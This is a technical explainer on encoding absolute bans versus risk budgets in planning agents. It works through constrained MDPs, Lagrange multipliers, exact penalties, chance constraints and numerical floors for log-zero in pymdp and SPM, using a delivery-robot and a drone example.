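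Some designers will not accept a policy that chooses at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites accountability and reproducibility as reasons, and gives autonomous driving as one field where randomisation is hard to defend. Without randomisation, the robot's only option within the budget is the long route, which lowers its average reward from −0.915 to −1.609. In larger problems, even deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet the budgets is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

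A positive budget also applies to an average over situations, so safe situations can offset dangerous ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the objective but subtracts 1 from a second total, whose average must not fall below zero. Being on the right adds 1 to both. If only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability two-thirds. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, that probability drops to one-third. The risky move is the same in both cases, but more frequent starts on the right raise the second total, which lets the agent make the move more often.

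The delivery robot would do the same. If half its deliveries went to buildings without stairs, a budget of 0.005 across all deliveries would let it take the short route every time in buildings with stairs. People in those buildings would face a 1% risk of a fall on each delivery, twice the figure the designer set.

Discounting loosens a positive budget further. At δ = 0.9, a fall at step 51 adds 0.9^51, or 0.0046, to the expected cost, so a policy that is certain to cause a fall at that step still satisfies a budget of 0.005. A designer who wants to allow one fall in two hundred deliveries has to leave the cost undiscounted. Since each delivery contains at most one fall, the budget is then a limit on the probability of a fall, which makes it a chance constraint.

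### Turning the budget into a price

The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a price. It adds the unspent budget to the objective, multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))

For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means solving an ordinary decision process with the reward r − λc. The maximum of L is never lower than the best reward within the budget, because the added term is positive or zero for any policy that meets the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

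With d = 0.005, the bound for the robot is the larger of two numbers:

- always short: −0.221 − 0.005λ
- always long: −1.609 + 0.005λ

The first falls as λ increases and the second rises. Both equal −0.915 at λ = 138.9. The coin-toss policy has the same reward, so the bound is exact. Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the original linear programme and its dual.

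Even the correct multiplier doesn't determine what the robot should do. At λ = 138.9, both routes have a penalised reward of −1.609, so every mixture of them is equally good. A planner given this multiplier may return the coin toss or "always take the short route", which uses twice the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, but random play is the only strategy the opponent can't exploit.

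Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example with a risk budget of 0.01, where the best policy within the budget takes a risky action 10% of the time. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes every other frequency from 0% to 100% optimal. They conclude that penalties alone are suitable for a risk budget of zero but not for a positive one.

When d = 0, by contrast, the long route scores −1.609 for any multiplier λ, and the short route scores −0.221 − 0.01λ. For every λ above 138.9, the long route is strictly better than the short route or any mixture of the two. A designer who sets λ ten times higher than needed therefore gets the same policy.

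### What a fall has to cost

The price connects directly to the preference distribution. Charging λ for a fall has the same effect as giving it a log-preference of −λ, or a preference probability of exp(−λ). A zero in P* is therefore an infinite multiplier. The price at which the robot's routes tie corresponds to a preference probability of about 5 × 10^-61. (Under the full risk term, the short route's entropy credit of 0.056 raises the tie from 138.9 to about 144.)

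If the chance of a fall on the short route is p, the routes tie at

λ = 1.386/p + 0.223

The 1.386 is the difference between the log-preferences for fast and late. Dividing it by p makes the multiplier rise steeply as falls become rarer.

| Chance of a fall on the short route | Price at which the routes tie | Equivalent preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| 0.01 | 138.9 | 5 × 10^-61 |
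| 0.001 | 1,387 | about 10^-602 |
| One in a million | about 1.4 million | about 10^-602,060 |

A finite price can nevertheless reproduce the infinite one whenever the model is finite and known and at least one policy is safe. A finite model has a finite number of deterministic policies. Each of them either never incurs the cost or has some positive expected cost. Let J_safe be the best reward among the safe ones, and choose λ larger than

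(J(π) − J_safe) / J_c(π)

for every unsafe deterministic policy π. All the unsafe ones then score below the best safe one. Randomising can't rescue them, since a randomised policy is optimal for an ordinary decision process only if it mixes deterministic policies that are themselves optimal. Above this threshold, the planner makes the same choice as it would with minus infinity.

The threshold depends on the smallest risk in the model, so a penalty that works in one building can fail in another. The next table shows how often the robot takes the short route under four ways of writing the constraint.

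| Constraint | Chance of a fall is 0.01 | Chance of a fall is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in P*, expected-log objective | Never | Never |
| CMDP with a budget of 0 | Never | Never |
| CMDP with a budget of 0.005 | Half the time | Always |
| Fixed price of 200 | Never | Always |

Every fixed penalty implies a threshold of this kind. With a penalty of 10,000, the robot accepts any short route where the chance of a fall is below about 0.00014. If the robot can vary its distance from the stairs continuously, and so make the risk arbitrarily small but never zero, no finite penalty will keep it off the short route. A designer may be content with that, because few people would ask a courier to give up speed to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, as a zero prior would require.

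The multiplier needed to keep the robot off the stairs also depends on the units of reward. If the designer doubles the rewards for arriving fast and late, the gap between the routes doubles, and the multiplier at which they tie rises from 138.9 to about 278. A multiplier of 200 was enough before but no longer is. A budget needs no adjustment because it refers only to falls, and a zero in P* needs none either.

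### Charging only for the excess

A different penalty handles positive budgets. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge a policy only for the part of its cost that exceeds the budget. For one constraint, their algorithm, P3O, maximises a local estimate of

J(π) − κ × max(0, J_c(π) − d)

where κ is a fixed penalty factor. They prove that this is an exact penalty. If κ is at least as large as the biggest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum, the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions, and κ doesn't have to go to infinity.

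For the robot with d = 0.005, the penalty is zero until the robot takes the short route more than half the time. Up to that point, more short trips mean more reward. Beyond it, if κ = 200, each extra unit of probability on the short route adds 1.389 in reward and 2 in penalty. The coin toss is therefore the only best policy, a result that a constant multiplier could not produce because its penalty does not bend at the budget.

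The condition on κ should be a strict inequality, κ > 138.9. At exactly 138.9, the penalty cancels the gain from taking the short route more than half the time, so every policy that takes it at least half the time is optimal, including the one that always takes it. The multiplier is rarely known in advance, so a sensible designer leaves a margin when choosing κ.

When the budget is zero and the cost is non-negative, max(0, J_c − 0) equals J_c, so the exact penalty is the same as the ordinary Lagrange multiplier term. This is why a large enough constant multiplier works for an absolute ban but fails for a partial one.

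Too large a margin causes trouble in learning. P3O evaluates a new policy using the states that the previous policy visited, which introduces an error. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows in proportion to κ, to the number of constraints and to the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies. Raising κ from 139 to 1.4 million therefore multiplies the error bound by about ten thousand. Offsetting that would require shrinking the permitted divergence between successive policies by a factor of about a hundred million, which would make learning extremely slow. An infinite κ would make the bound useless. In practice, Zhang and colleagues either raise κ gradually up to a maximum or normalise the estimates of reward and cost so that one fixed κ works for several tasks.

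### When failure comes late

The robot's fall follows immediately from its choice of route, but in many systems failure becomes unavoidable well before it happens, as when a car enters a bend too fast to stay on the road. Massiani and colleagues study how large a penalty has to be in such cases. They use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Every path from a state outside the kernel ends in failure, even though the state itself may look fine.

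Their main theorem covers systems in which each action has one definite result and in which failure outside the kernel takes at most T steps. There is then a finite threshold above which the penalised problem has only safe solutions, and these are also the best solutions of the constrained problem. In discrete time, a sufficient value is

p* = [R × (1 − δ^(T+1))/(1 − δ) + Δ/δ − V_min] / δ^T

R is the highest reward available outside the kernel. Δ is the highest reward for an action that leads to a doomed state minus the lowest reward for one that leads to a viable state. V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe behaviour. The bracket measures the most an agent could gain by giving up on safety. Dividing by δ^T corrects for delay, because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives T steps later.

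The correction for discounting can account for most of the penalty's size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and δ is 0.9. By this formula, a penalty of 23 is enough if failure takes at most 10 steps, but if it can take 50 steps, the penalty must be about 2,150. A penalty of minus infinity needs no correction because it stays infinite after discounting.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a robot on a shelf. Its reward is −1 per unit of time while it drives to the safe end and +1 per unit of time while it falls off the other. With the shelf length, speed and discounting from their plots, the formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 295 if it lasts five. A smaller penalty is therefore enough if it is applied at the earliest sign of failure instead of at the crash.

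The necessary penalty depends on the rewards as well as the delay. In a second example, a satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. The researchers computed the values on a grid of 401 by 301 states with δ = 0.6. When the satellite earned a reward only at its target orbit, any penalty above zero made the solution safe. When they rewarded it for being near the target distance regardless of its speed, some doomed states had a reward of 1, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136, because the rewards in some safe states were low enough that a smaller penalty would have made failure the better option. Adding small rewards to speed up learning can therefore make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

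The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot, because its short route only sometimes leads to a fall. The authors expect the theorem to extend to random systems if the agent has states from which it can avoid failure regardless of random events. Where no such states exist, they recommend a positive risk budget. A fall with probability p that comes T steps after the decision enters the total as p × δ^T × the penalty, so a smaller chance or a longer delay raises the penalty needed to deter the fall. The guarantee also fails when a neural network approximates the values, because changing the value of a doomed state can then change the values of safe ones.

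### Multipliers during training

Usually nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm learns it alongside the policy. After each round of experience it applies the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The policy, meanwhile, learns to maximise reward at the current price. This is the primal-dual method.

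Suppose that the delivery robot starts with λ = 0 and α = 1,000, has a budget of 0.005, measures its fall rate perfectly and picks the best route for the current price in each round. The short route is over budget by 0.005, so the price rises by 5 each time the robot takes it. After 28 rounds the price reaches 140, and the robot switches to the long route. That puts it under budget, so the price drops to 135 and the robot switches back. It then alternates between the two routes forever. Its average over many rounds matches the coin toss, but none of its individual policies does.

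Both faults appear in real systems. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes the Lagrangian method as simple to implement but often violating the constraint during training, because the multiplier may be too low at a given moment. Any guarantee applies only once training has converged. The early falls may not matter if the robot trains in a simulator, but they do if it trains in an office.

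Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trace the oscillation to the delay between a violation and the price's response. Their method adds a second charge that acts at once, but only while the policy is over budget. The total multiplier becomes

λ + α_c × (excess cost) / (squared gradient of the cost)

The gradient measures how much the cost changes when the policy's parameters change slightly, and α_c, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the method is meant to remove. Where the cost is very sensitive to the parameters, the extra penalty is small, so the policy doesn't become needlessly cautious.

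Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. The cost limit was 25 per episode. For six of the tasks, the table gives the average return and, in brackets, the average cost over the last 100 rounds of training. PPO-Lag applies the ordinary primal-dual method to a common learning algorithm.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag |
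|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) |

CSPO's average cost stayed under the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lag's went over it on four. On HalfCheetah, however, four other methods got higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit. One of them, FOCOPS, reached a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3.

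These results provide little evidence about an absolute ban. A limit of 25 permits many violations per episode, and the experiments compare how well the methods stay just below it. The theory behind CSPO also assumes that some policy keeps its cost below the budget by a margin. With a budget of zero and a non-negative cost, no such policy can exist.

When the budget is zero, J_c(π) − 0 is never negative, so the update rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it. This helps in the robot's case. The multiplier rises by 10 per round, reaches 140 after 14 rounds and stays there, and the robot keeps to the long route. But a neural-network policy that picks actions at random usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so its expected cost never reaches zero and the multiplier keeps rising for as long as training continues.

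When the budget is positive, the optimal λ is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising the robot's budget from 0.005 to 0.006 lets it take the short route 60% of the time and improves its average reward by 0.139, which is 0.001 × 138.9. A designer can use λ directly to decide whether a stricter safety standard is worth the lost reward. With a zero budget, the λ at which training stops depends on the step size and the length of the run, and only the smallest λ sufficient to enforce the constraint measures this gain. A zero in P* does not provide any measure of the tradeoff between reward and safety.

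Rare failures are hard to learn from in either case. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue that a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise carries no information about nearby danger, so the agent has to collide many times before it learns to stay away. They instead sample states from a small region around each collision and penalize the policy according to how often it would choose the action that led to the collision. In simulated robot navigation, this led to fewer collisions than methods that relied on the plain cost.

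If the delivery robot learns from sampled trips, a plain penalty fails once falls are rare enough. At a risk of one in a million per trip, a batch of 1,000 short trips contains no fall 99.9% of the time, and the short route then looks better by 1.386, however large the penalty. In the remaining batches, a single fall with a penalty of 1.4 million lowers the average by about 1,400. A planner that already had the transition model could work out which route is better before the first trip.

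## Allowing a small probability of violation

A chance constraint lets the forbidden outcome happen, but only up to a stated probability ε:

P(fall) ≤ ε

At ε = 0, this is the almost-sure constraint that a zero in P* imposes under the expected-log objective. A positive ε lifts the absolute ban on falls, but the designer still doesn't have to choose a penalty for them. The designer sets how often the robot may fall, and the solver computes the penalty, as it did for the CMDP budget of 0.005.

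### A limit on the agent's belief

Active inference had no standard form of chance constraint when van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, proposed one. Their agent plans by minimising the Bethe free energy, a relative of expected free energy that gives no credit for gathering information. The constraint applies to q(x), the agent's belief about a future state x, and requires at least 1 − ε of that belief to lie in a safe region S:

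∫_S q(x) dx ≥ 1 − ε

Let Φ be the probability of S before any correction. If 1 − Φ is no larger than ε, the belief stays as it is. Otherwise, by their Theorem 1, the corrected belief is

- (1 − ε)/Φ × q(x) inside S
- ε/(1 − Φ) × q(x) outside S

The correction rescales the two parts of the belief without changing the relative probabilities within either part. On the delivery robot's short route, Φ is 0.99. With ε = 0.001, the probability of a fall drops from 0.01 to 0.001, and the probability of a fast arrival rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

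The Lagrange multiplier behind this correction is

η = log(εΦ) − log(1 − ε) − log(1 − Φ)

The paper describes η as positive when the constraint is active, but its formula gives a negative η whenever the correction applies. The negative sign is correct because the equations multiply the belief inside the safe region S by exp(−η), which exceeds one only if η is negative. Solvers for inequality constraints usually force multipliers to be positive, which here would push belief out of S.

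The size of η is the logarithm of the factor by which the correction raises the odds of safety. In the example, the odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1, a factor of about 10, so η has a size of 2.3.

### Letting epsilon go to zero

With Φ still at 0.99, an ε of one in a million gives a multiplier of size 9.2. For small ε, its size is close to log(1/ε) − 4.6, so every thousandfold cut in ε adds about 6.9. As ε approaches zero, the multiplier's size grows without limit, and the corrected belief approaches zero outside S and the original belief divided by Φ inside it.

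That cut-off is exact conditioning, which penalizes the short route by only 0.010. So the ban can be very weak even when the multiplier is infinite. The robot can end up believing it won't fall when its real chance of falling is still 1%.

The correction makes an agent safer only if it changes what the agent does. In van de Laar and colleagues' scheme, the agent predicts the next states from its current plan, corrects the prediction, picks the actions that best fit the corrected belief, and then predicts again. If large actions carry no penalty, these steps settle when the prediction meets the limit without correction. If the agent also has a prior that favours small actions, they can settle before that point, and van de Laar and colleagues report that violations then last longer. An implementer should therefore test the uncorrected prediction for the chosen plan against the limit.

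The corrected belief has a jump at the edge of S, which makes later calculations unwieldy, so their software approximates it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The Gaussian no longer meets the limit exactly, so the algorithm repeats the correction until the excess falls below a small tolerance. If S is everything above some height, a Gaussian always has some probability outside it, so with ε = 0 the loop can stop only because of the tolerance, which is then the effective ε.

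### A drone in a downdraft

Van de Laar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that has to stay above a height of 1. At each step, its height changes by the action it takes plus a random gust with a variance of 0.2. The agent controlling it is given the average wind at each step and the variance, but not the actual gust. For five steps in the middle of the run, a downdraft pushes the drone towards the limit. One agent had a chance constraint with ε = 0.01 and looked one step ahead. The other had a goal prior, a Gaussian preference centred on a height of 2, with a variance chosen so that 1% of its probability lay below 1.

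Over 10,000 runs, the share of chance-constrained drones below the safe height mostly stayed under 1%, while the share of goal-driven drones systematically exceeded 1%. The paper attributes this difference to the chance constraint applying to the posterior belief, which the agent holds after combining everything in its model. The goal prior is only one ingredient of that belief, so the posterior can depart from it.

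The choice of goal height explains much of the gap. The goal-driven agent steers for a height of 2, and a gust with a variance of 0.2 carries a drone from there to below 1 about 1.3% of the time. Raising the goal to 2.04 would have reduced this to 1%. If the variance doubled, the goal would have to be 2.47 to achieve the same rate. The experiment therefore shows that the designer of a goal-driven agent has to work out the right goal for each level of wind, while the chance-constrained agent does this itself. It doesn't show that an agent with a goal prior can't stay within a limit.

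Above a height of 2, where both agents were safe, the goal-driven agent steered back down, while the chance-constrained agent did nothing until it fell below its threshold again.

Neither agent had a zero in its preferences, since a Gaussian is positive everywhere. The effect of a zero is easy to calculate, though. For the next step to be safe with probability 1 − ε, the drone has to plan for this height:

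| Allowed chance of violation | Planned height |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.57 |
| 0.01 | 2.04 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 |
| One in a million | 3.13 |
| One in a trillion | 4.15 |
| 0 | None |

Cutting the risk from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about 1.1 more units of height. No finite height brings it to zero, because Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a zero in P* would give every plan a score of minus infinity. If the designer assumed that no gust exceeds 1.5, a height of 2.5 would satisfy even the absolute ban. Whether the ban is workable here therefore depends on an assumption about gusts so strong that nobody may ever have recorded one.

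### Per step or over the whole trajectory

The drone's 1% limit applies to each time step separately, so the chance of a violation during a whole flight can be much higher. If the wind holds the drone at its threshold for fifty steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole trajectory. At ε = 0 the two forms agree, because events of probability zero still have probability zero when combined. With a positive ε, the designer has to say which one they mean.

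By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this to replace a joint limit with one limit per step, where the per-step limits add up to no more than the joint limit. For a joint limit of 1% over fifty steps, an equal split allows 0.02% per step, and the drone's planned height rises from 2.04 to 2.58.

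The split need not be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) allocates the total allowed probability of violation where it improves the objective the most. For a robot that passes one narrow landing and then takes 49 steps along a wide corridor, the plan could allow a probability of 0.0051 at the landing and 0.0001 at each of the other steps.

Boole's inequality often overestimates the risk of a violation, because it counts a violation that lasts ten steps ten times. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that ignoring correlations between time steps makes the method more conservative as the number of steps grows. If an engineer models the same flight with 500 short steps instead of 50, each step gets a tenth of its previous allowance, although the flight is no more dangerous.

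### Limits with no final step

Many systems have no natural last step. Splitting ε equally among infinitely many steps leaves each step with zero, and any fixed positive limit per step allows a violation eventually. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) call it "still an open challenge" to find a good policy for such systems without overly cautious approximations.

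The proposal adds memory to the state. One extra variable records whether the trajectory has been safe so far. A second equals 1 at the step of the first violation and 0 at every other step. A trajectory can have only one first violation, so the expected total of the second variable is the probability of ever violating the constraint. This turns the problem into a CMDP in which that total can be at most ε. The total is not discounted, so late violations count in full, and a third variable tracks the discount on everything else.

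Under this formulation, such a limit is possible only if the chance that the first violation happens at step t shrinks fast enough for the total over all t to stay below ε. A drone that must stay under a fixed ceiling in steady Gaussian wind can't meet this condition for any ε below 1, because each step carries at least some fixed positive chance of a drop below the safe height. However, Cordiano and colleagues show that the limit can hold even with unbounded noise if the disturbances fade over time or shrink as the system approaches its target.

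They trained neural networks to solve the problem for a simulated vehicle that steers around a rectangular obstacle, with ε = 0.1. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. They then tried 185 starting points with 500 runs each. The collision rate was within the 10% limit for 168 starting points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and above 20% for 6, reaching 71% in the worst case. They attribute such deviations to approximation error or too little training data. The trained networks therefore don't yet meet the limit from every starting point. The 200 runs also lasted only 30 steps each, so they provide little evidence about an unlimited horizon.

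Cordiano and colleagues claim that their penalty updates converge to a single deterministic policy that meets the limit, but the theorem they invoke requires the risk of successive policies to converge. With a limit of 0.005, the delivery robot's risk would not converge, because the robot would keep switching routes however small the penalty updates became.

### How planners use up the allowance

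If ε is positive, an optimiser will violate the constraint, up to that probability, wherever doing so raises its expected reward. In the CMDP example, a fall had a reward of 0 and a late arrival −1.609. If someone closed the short route, a robot with a budget of 0.005 would maximise its expected reward by deliberately falling down the stairs on one delivery in two hundred.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in simulation in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. A vehicle had to reach a target among obstacles with a probability of at least 0.6, using as little motion as possible. The standard controller sometimes kept the vehicle near the start, which counted as a failure but used almost no motion. In an environment with scattered obstacles, its failed runs averaged 0.73 on the measure of motion, compared with 9.21 for its successful runs.

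Their remedy is to minimise only the cost of trajectories that stay safe, because the battery use of a crashed quadcopter doesn't matter. Successful runs then had a cost of 7.04 and failed ones 4.10, because the vehicle now failed while attempting a risky short cut rather than by not trying. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a violation does. If a room reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C, the occupants recover, so it is reasonable to trade some discomfort for a lower bill. Schmid and colleagues argue that such a trade makes no sense when the violation is a plane crash.

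A joint limit also gives no protection after the first violation. In the formulation of Cordiano and colleagues, later violations don't count, so the best policy ignores safety from then on. After their vehicle hit the obstacle, it followed the path that was optimal without regard to safety. If a robot can get up after a fall and then knock someone over, its designer needs a penalty that counts every violation.

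Chance constraints have another weakness when the agent can't observe the state directly. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint averages over everything the agent might observe later. Suppose the sensors will show a clear path 95% of the time, with no risk, and an ambiguous one 5% of the time, with a 20% risk of falling. The average risk is 1%, so the plan satisfies ε = 0.01, even though the robot would continue along the ambiguous path knowing the risk was 20%. Their alternative has two parameters. One sets how safe the agent must believe itself to be at each step of a possible future, and the other sets what share of futures may fall short of that. If both parameters allow 1%, the plan is rejected, because 5% of its futures fall short.

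### Choosing epsilon

No policy can meet an ε smaller than the safest available policy's probability of violation. Schmid and colleagues recommend computing that policy first, ignoring cost, to confirm that the chosen ε is achievable.

Above that minimum, it is better to base ε on how many times the system will act than to pick a round number. A company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day and will accept one fall a year needs an ε of about 2.7 × 10^-6 per delivery. Confirming that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 1.1 million deliveries without a fall, so in practice the probability of a fall has to be estimated with a model.

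The designer can also look at what safety costs before settling on a limit. Schmid and colleagues raised the reward for safety in steps and recorded the results for a vehicle that could go through a narrow slit or around the obstacle:

| Reward for safety | Share of runs that failed | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 54% | 12.4 |
| 16 | 53% | 12.6 |
| 18 | 36% | 14.6 |
| 20 | 4% | 17.0 |

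Going from the first row to the last cuts the failure rate from 54% to 4% and raises the cost by 37%. A designer might have picked a failure rate of 36% without these figures, but probably wouldn't after seeing them.

Setting ε to zero in software may not produce an absolute ban. mpi-sppy's *Chance Constraints*, a documentation page for an optimisation library, gives the allowed violation a default of zero, which means that the constraint must hold in every scenario the user supplies. Scenarios that the user left out don't count. Cordiano and colleagues compared their method with a planner that had to avoid the obstacle in all 25 sampled disturbances, and that planner still hit it in 17% of runs. (It also ran under a time limit of ten seconds per decision, which may have made it worse.)

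One reason not to choose an ε at all is that a chance constraint is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists credible probabilities as the main requirement of chance constraints. It compares these constraints with conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes, and with robust planning, which guards against every model in a specified set. Conditional value at risk needs good estimates of rare events and robust planning needs a justified set, so both also depend on the quality of their inputs. Another reason is that a chance constraint ignores how severe a violation is, so a drone that dips just below the safe height counts the same as one that hits the ground.

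A threshold is also arbitrary because what it permits depends on what counts as one decision. With a limit of 1%, a planner can accept two errands with a 0.6% risk each if it considers them separately, but must refuse them if it treats them as a single trip, because the combined risk is about 1.2%. An absolute ban rules out the errands either way, since each carries some risk.

The strongest objection is that for some harms no probability is acceptable. A designer can act on this view when a safe plan exists. The delivery robot has a safe plan, and setting ε = 0 only makes the robot arrive later. No flight is completely safe for the drone in Gaussian wind, so its designer must either keep it on the ground or accept some risk. The flying height the designer chooses determines that risk, even if they never state an ε.

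## Replacing minus infinity with a finite number

Planning software often replaces a zero in the preferences with a small positive number before it takes the logarithm. A designer who writes in a zero to refuse any risk can therefore still end up with a robot that takes the stairs.

Replacing minus infinity with a finite number avoids a numerical error. On the delivery robot's long, safe route, the predicted probability of a fall is 0 and its log-preference is minus infinity. The KL divergence treats their product as zero by convention, but in floating-point arithmetic the product is "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. A program that follows the formula literally therefore gives the safe route a score of NaN.

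Some software defines both an infinite and a finite value for the log of zero. One example is salmon_core's *math.rs*, part of a program that does most of its probability calculations in logarithms but is not a planner. It sets the log of zero to minus infinity and also provides −10 billion for places where infinity would spread NaNs. If the delivery robot's log-preference for a fall were −10 billion, it would take the short route only if the chance of a fall was below about one in seven billion. Active inference software uses finite values much closer to zero.

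### The floors in pymdp and SPM

The Python package pymdp simulates active inference agents. In version 0.0.7.1, the function `log_stable`, in the code written for the numerical library JAX, raises any number below a floor to that floor and then takes the logarithm. The floor is the machine epsilon of Python's standard number type, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the type can represent. Python uses double precision, which has 53 significant bits according to the University of Helsinki's *Chapter 1 Numerical mathematics*, so the floor is 2^-52, or about 2.2 × 10^-16, and the log of zero becomes −36.0. With the single-precision epsilon of 1.19 × 10^-7, it would become −15.9.

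Most of pymdp's low-level mathematics comes from SPM, a MATLAB package. The pymdp test scripts contain a copy of SPM's logarithm function, which adds 10^-16 to every number before taking the log, so the log of zero becomes −36.8. Other releases of either package may use different constants, so an implementer should read the function in the release they run.

Both floors erase differences between very small probabilities. Outcomes with preferences of 10^-20 and 10^-60 both get a log-preference close to the floor's, so the designer can't strengthen a penalty by writing a smaller probability.

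The examples in pymdp avoid this problem by entering preferences as signed scores instead of probabilities. One demonstration gives a reward a score of 1, a punishment −2, and a neutral observation 0. These scores work like log-preferences with an arbitrary constant added, so a designer can strengthen a penalty by making its score more negative. This fails if the program converts the scores to probabilities and back. A score of −1,000 then becomes a probability too small for double precision, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the floor makes its logarithm about −36.

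A designer can also make the mistake of copying the robot's P* of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 into the score array, where 0 means "neutral" rather than "forbidden". Exponentiating and normalising these scores gives preference probabilities of 0.50 for arriving fast, 0.27 for arriving late and 0.22 for falling, so the robot would consider a fall almost as good as a late delivery.

Zeros elsewhere in the model may behave differently. The file that contains `log_stable` also has a cross-entropy function with no floor. It returns zero when the first probability is zero, which avoids the NaN, and infinity when the first is positive and the second is zero. This is the right behaviour for a ban, but the file uses the function to compare the agent's beliefs about states with the prior over those states, not to score preferences.

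The MATLAB test scripts normalise the transition model, in which each column lists the probabilities of the next states. If a column contains only zeros, the division gives NaNs, which the scripts replace with equal probabilities. A designer who tried to ban an action by setting its transition probabilities to zero would instead make it equally likely to lead to any state.

### The delivery robot with a floor

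With a floor of 10^-16 in place of the zero, the risk of the short route is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.8) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/10^-16) = 0.211 + 0.322 = 0.533

The long route still has a risk of 1.609, which is now higher than the short route's, so the robot prefers the short route. At γ = 1, the softmax gives the short route a probability of 0.75. The ban has become a penalty of 36.8 per fall, but keeping the robot off the stairs takes a penalty of about 144. The program reports no error, and the designer's preference array still contains a zero.

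The robot prefers the short route whenever the chance of a fall is below about 4.3%. The next table compares this floor with others. The smallest ordinary double-precision number is 2.2 × 10^-308.

| Floor | Log of zero | Probability of the short route at a 1% risk | Robot prefers the short route at risks below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 × 10^-7 | −15.9 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 2.2 × 10^-16 | −36.0 | 0.75 | 4.4% |
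| 10^-16 | −36.8 | 0.75 | 4.3% |
| 2.2 × 10^-308 | −708.4 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| None (a true zero) | −∞ | 0 | No risk above zero |

Lowering the floor helps, but even the smallest ordinary number leaves the robot willing to accept a fall on one trip in a thousand.

A higher precision makes the robot less safe here. One pymdp notebook sets γ to 16. At that value, with a floor of 10^-16, the odds in favour of the short route rise from 3:1 to about 30 million:1.

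A test won't reveal the floor if the short route ends in a fall every time, because the route's risk is then 36.8 and the robot correctly avoids it. A better test sets the chance of a fall to one in a million and checks that the probability of the short route is exactly zero.

A floor does less harm in the prior over actions, because the program doesn't multiply the penalty by a small chance of a fall. The floor multiplies a banned plan's weight by 10^-16, so at γ = 1 the plan can compete only if its expected free energy is better than the allowed plans' by about 36.8. However, in a planner that multiplies expected free energy by γ but leaves the prior unchanged, a γ of 16 reduces that margin to 2.3.

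### Testing for forbidden outcomes before scoring

A safer design keeps the forbidden outcomes out of the preference distribution. The designer stores them in a separate list of true-or-false values, called a mask. Unlike the action mask described earlier, this one marks outcomes or states. For every decision, the planner then

1. predicts the outcomes of each policy;
2. adds up the probability of the forbidden outcomes at each step;
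3. deletes any policy for which a total is above zero;
4. scores the remaining policies with a preference distribution that covers only allowed outcomes.

For the robot, the total is 0.01 on the short route and 0 on the long route. The planner deletes the short route and gives the long route a probability of 1. The program never takes the logarithm of zero, so it needs neither infinity nor a floor, and the result doesn't depend on γ or on the scale of the rewards. The planner can also record that it rejected the short route because of a 1% chance of a fall, which a large finite score would not make clear.

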